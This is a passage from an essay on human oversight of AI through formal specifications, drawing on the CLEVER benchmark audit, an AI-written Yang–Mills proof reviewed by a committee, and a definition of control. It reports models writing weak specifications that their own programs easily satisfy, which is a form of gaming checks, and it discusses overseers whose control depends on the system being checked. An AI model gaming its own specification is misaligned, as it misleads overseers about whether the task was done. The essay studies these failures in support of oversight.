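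Automated testing can search for bad cases that nobody has listed, but it misses many of them. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier project that tested the CLEVER specifications this way and flagged 18 of the 161 problems, whereas the audit found 80 faulty references.

Proving expected consequences is more demanding. A correct specification of sorting should imply that the output is as long as the input. Anyone trying to prove this from the sample property above would fail and discover what was missing. The method finds only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for, and deciding which consequences to expect is much of the work of writing the specification.

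The most basic consequence is that some program can meet the specification, and the second stage of CLEVER tests this. That test exposed only about half of the faulty references. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. They did so for 34 problems with Claude, 33 with GPT-5.4 and 24 with Kimi. This happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker, because a weaker specification is easier to meet. A failed proof can also be hard to interpret. Two problems depended on unproved conjectures, one of them about the Collatz sequence, so an agent could fail at those without making a mistake.

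The most productive check in the audit was comparing specifications that two parties had written separately. Trying to prove a draft equivalent to the reference exposed most of the faulty references, because the proof failed at a particular input where the two disagreed. But a disagreement does not show which specification is right, and for 13 problems both were defensible. Showing an overseer the disputed input gives them a small, concrete question of the kind that Ashby's halving method requires.

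An AI-written specification can be equivalent to the reference and still be wrong. At least one agent proved its draft equivalent to the reference for 73 problems, but in five of them the reference, or a definition it used, was faulty. In some of these five, both specifications contained the same mistake, and in others nothing could satisfy either one. In CLEVER, two specifications are equivalent if every program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs, so any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent. For example, a specification that requires a whole number between 5 and 6 would count as equivalent to one that requires a number whose square is −1. Comparing verdicts input by input, or requiring a working program for each specification, would avoid this.

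### When the same model writes the program

Designers have often let chance complete a selection, but Ashby points out that a source is random only in relation to the system in question. Yesterday's price of a gold share could serve as a random number in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but would be a bad choice in a study of financial markets. The same applies to all these checks. A second draft, for example, is useful as a check only to the extent that its mistakes are unrelated to those in the first.

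If each of two drafts has a 10% chance of omitting a given requirement, and the omissions are independent, both omit it 1% of the time. If half of the omissions come from a misunderstanding that affects every draft by the same model, both omit it a little over 5% of the time. More drafts from that model cannot reduce the figure below 5%.

The problem is worse when the same model writes the specification and the program, because a misreading of the English then enters both and the proof connecting them is still valid. GPT-5.4 proved a program correct against its own specification for 153 of 157 feasible problems, but only 142 of those specifications had passed as reasonable readings. In the other 11 cases, someone who saw only the proof would have had no warning. Claude did better, losing only a few problems this way. Training a model to produce finished proofs also rewards it for writing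 specifications that are easy to meet, whether or not it understands the task.

An overseer can reduce this risk by settling the specification before work on the program starts, and by having different models write the two. Different models may still share misunderstandings, since they learn from much of the same text. The audit gives some reassurance, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi, between them, also blamed the reference for 77 of the 81 problems that the final annotation marked as faulty. But the agreement of Thakur and colleagues, who had written the benchmark and had some reason to defend it, is better evidence than the agreement between models.

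### Where the checking stops

Each check compares a draft with a standard that may also be wrong. The CLEVER audit used several standards. The first was the English descriptions, and the human references were supposed to settle what those descriptions meant. Agents then judged the references, Sosso and colleagues inspected the best agent's judgements, and Thakur and colleagues confirmed the results. The process stopped when the people involved agreed, although Thakur and colleagues were also interpreting other people's words, because the problems came from an older benchmark called HumanEval.

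Ashby described a similar regress, in which it takes a regulator to make a regulator, and ended it with natural selection. This explains how good regulators can exist without a first designer, but it doesn't show that a regulator is good for anything except what selection favoured. Something like selection improves specifications that many people use. If a definition in Mathlib were wrong, someone would probably find that an expected theorem could not be proved, and correct the definition. A specification that an AI system has just written for one hospital has not been tested by use in this way.

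Miranda ends the regress with a judge. He criticizes QEDBench, a benchmark for which experts spent over 1,000 hours grading mathematical proofs in ordinary language. He thinks this effort is misplaced, because once somebody has translated a proof into Lean, the kernel checks it automatically. The judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant, and for this, he writes, there is "no formal oracle". He doesn't argue the point at length, but it is hard to see how there could be one. A formal test of whether a specification matches somebody's intention would have to contain a formal description of that intention, which could be wrong in the same ways.

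The two answers are compatible, since Ashby explains where competent judges come from and Miranda explains why we need them, but they lead to different practices. Following Ashby, an overseer could put specifications into use and discard the ones that fail, whereas Miranda's answer requires someone to judge them first. Ashby's approach is reasonable when a specification's errors are easy to see and do little harm, but reckless when the specification controls something irreversible.

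Miranda warns that a group of AI judges can be confidently wrong together. People are unreliable too, since they wrote the 80 faulty references. One remedy is to give the judge less to read. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a theorem behind a major result in quantum complexity theory. The team copied the theorem's statement into a single file, together with every definition it needs from outside Mathlib, and left the proof blank. Someone still has to audit this file, but not the rest of the library, and a separate program confirms that the full proof establishes exactly that statement without extra axioms. In a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Auguste Poiroux describes the same division of labour in a project that used an AI agent. His team checked the critical Lean statements by hand and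 revised the informal text when the formal version had gone wrong.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In autumn 2026 five experts had to do this job for a famous problem. OpenAI had an AI-written proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without matter, exists as a mathematical object. The proof was in Lean, so a computer could check whether each step was valid. An informal version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

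The committee reported on its work in a series of statements. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI had supplied a formal theorem as the test of its own claim, but at first this was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

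The proof was valid but the specification was too weak, whereas most people worry that AI-written proofs will be wrong. Lean could not have detected the weakness, because the proof did establish the theorem as written. Finding it required people who knew what a Yang–Mills theory must be like and could turn that knowledge into further conditions. They used the method of expected consequences, which worked because physicists broadly agree on which consequences to expect. A committee examining a formal definition of "helpful" would have much less agreement to rely on.

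The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Scientists consider giving proper credit part of doing the job correctly, but none of the theorems Lean checked covered it.

Critics had objected that the committee was withholding the proof while it worked. The committee, whose experts vouched for the theorem, replied that checking before release had proved valuable, but that the group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it. It wanted physicists to discuss the policy openly, preferably under a professional society, and until then it would release material without waiting. On the same day it published everything it still held, marked as unassessed and with the known problems listed.

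### What control requires of the overseer

The overseer need not write the specification if experts can correct one that an AI system or its developer drafted. But it is unclear how much an overseer can hand over and still be in control. Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. They expect an entity in control to keep resetting its goals, but they do not require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can still get what they care about.

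This definition doesn't require the overseer to write the predicate. Chin and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and the people or systems responsible for the parts can set their own goals if these are sufficiently aligned with the goals above. A hospital's medical director may decide that no patient should get a drug that their allergies rule out, and leave the list of dangerous combinations to pharmacists or an AI system. The director remains in control if the list serves that purpose. Goals can also be vague, which predicates can't be, so somebody usually has to fill in details that the goal's owner never considered.

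However, the overseer must still contribute something. If the AI system also proposed that the hospital should worry about allergies and chose how much risk was acceptable, and the director would have agreed to any other policy, then the director has not set a goal.

Requiring the overseer to approve the predicate can add very little information. A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit. An overseer who approves 99 drafts in 100 supplies about 0.08 bits per draft on average, and one who would approve anything supplies none. Approval can also go out of date as goals change. If the hospital starts treating children, a list that the director approved for adults would be wrong even though nobody had altered it.

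Control also does not require the overseer to approve every predicate, because a hierarchy of goals would be pointless if the person at the top had to sign off on every detail. The exception is a predicate that guards irreversible actions, where the overseer's goals can have an effect only through informed approval in advance.

Being able to change the predicate is the only requirement that follows directly from the definition. Chin and colleagues treat this ability as part of control. Someone who can have a specification replaced has it even if they wrote none of the specification, and writing every line is not enough if they can no longer alter it.

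Permission to make changes is not enough, though. Chin and colleagues also require a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and each part can fail for an overseer who relies on AI drafts. The overseer has to find out that the verifier is giving bad verdicts, which may be slow if the same AI system writes the reports. Then the overseer has to explain what should change. Rejecting a single verdict is easy, but it corrects the verdict on only one output and leaves the drafter to decide all the others again. A new draft could fix that verdict and change fifty that nobody had complained about. Comparing the drafts would help here too, because a program could look for outputs on which the old and new versions disagree and show the overseer a sample.

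Finally, an overseer's change to the specification has to take effect. In Ashby's diagram, the controller C can affect the outcome only through the regulator R. An overseer is in the same position if they can change the specification only by asking the AI system that drafted it. If that system is also the one being checked, the overseer's control depends on its cooperation. Using a different drafter would reduce this dependence. So would keeping a fallback that needs no drafter, such as a short list of permitted actions or an order to reject everything, because an overseer can send either in a few bits.

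Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. A supplier that sells a dosing agent to a hospital may keep the right to update the agent's specification. Even if the hospital's doctors read and approved every line, the supplier could still change the definition of a safe dose a week later.
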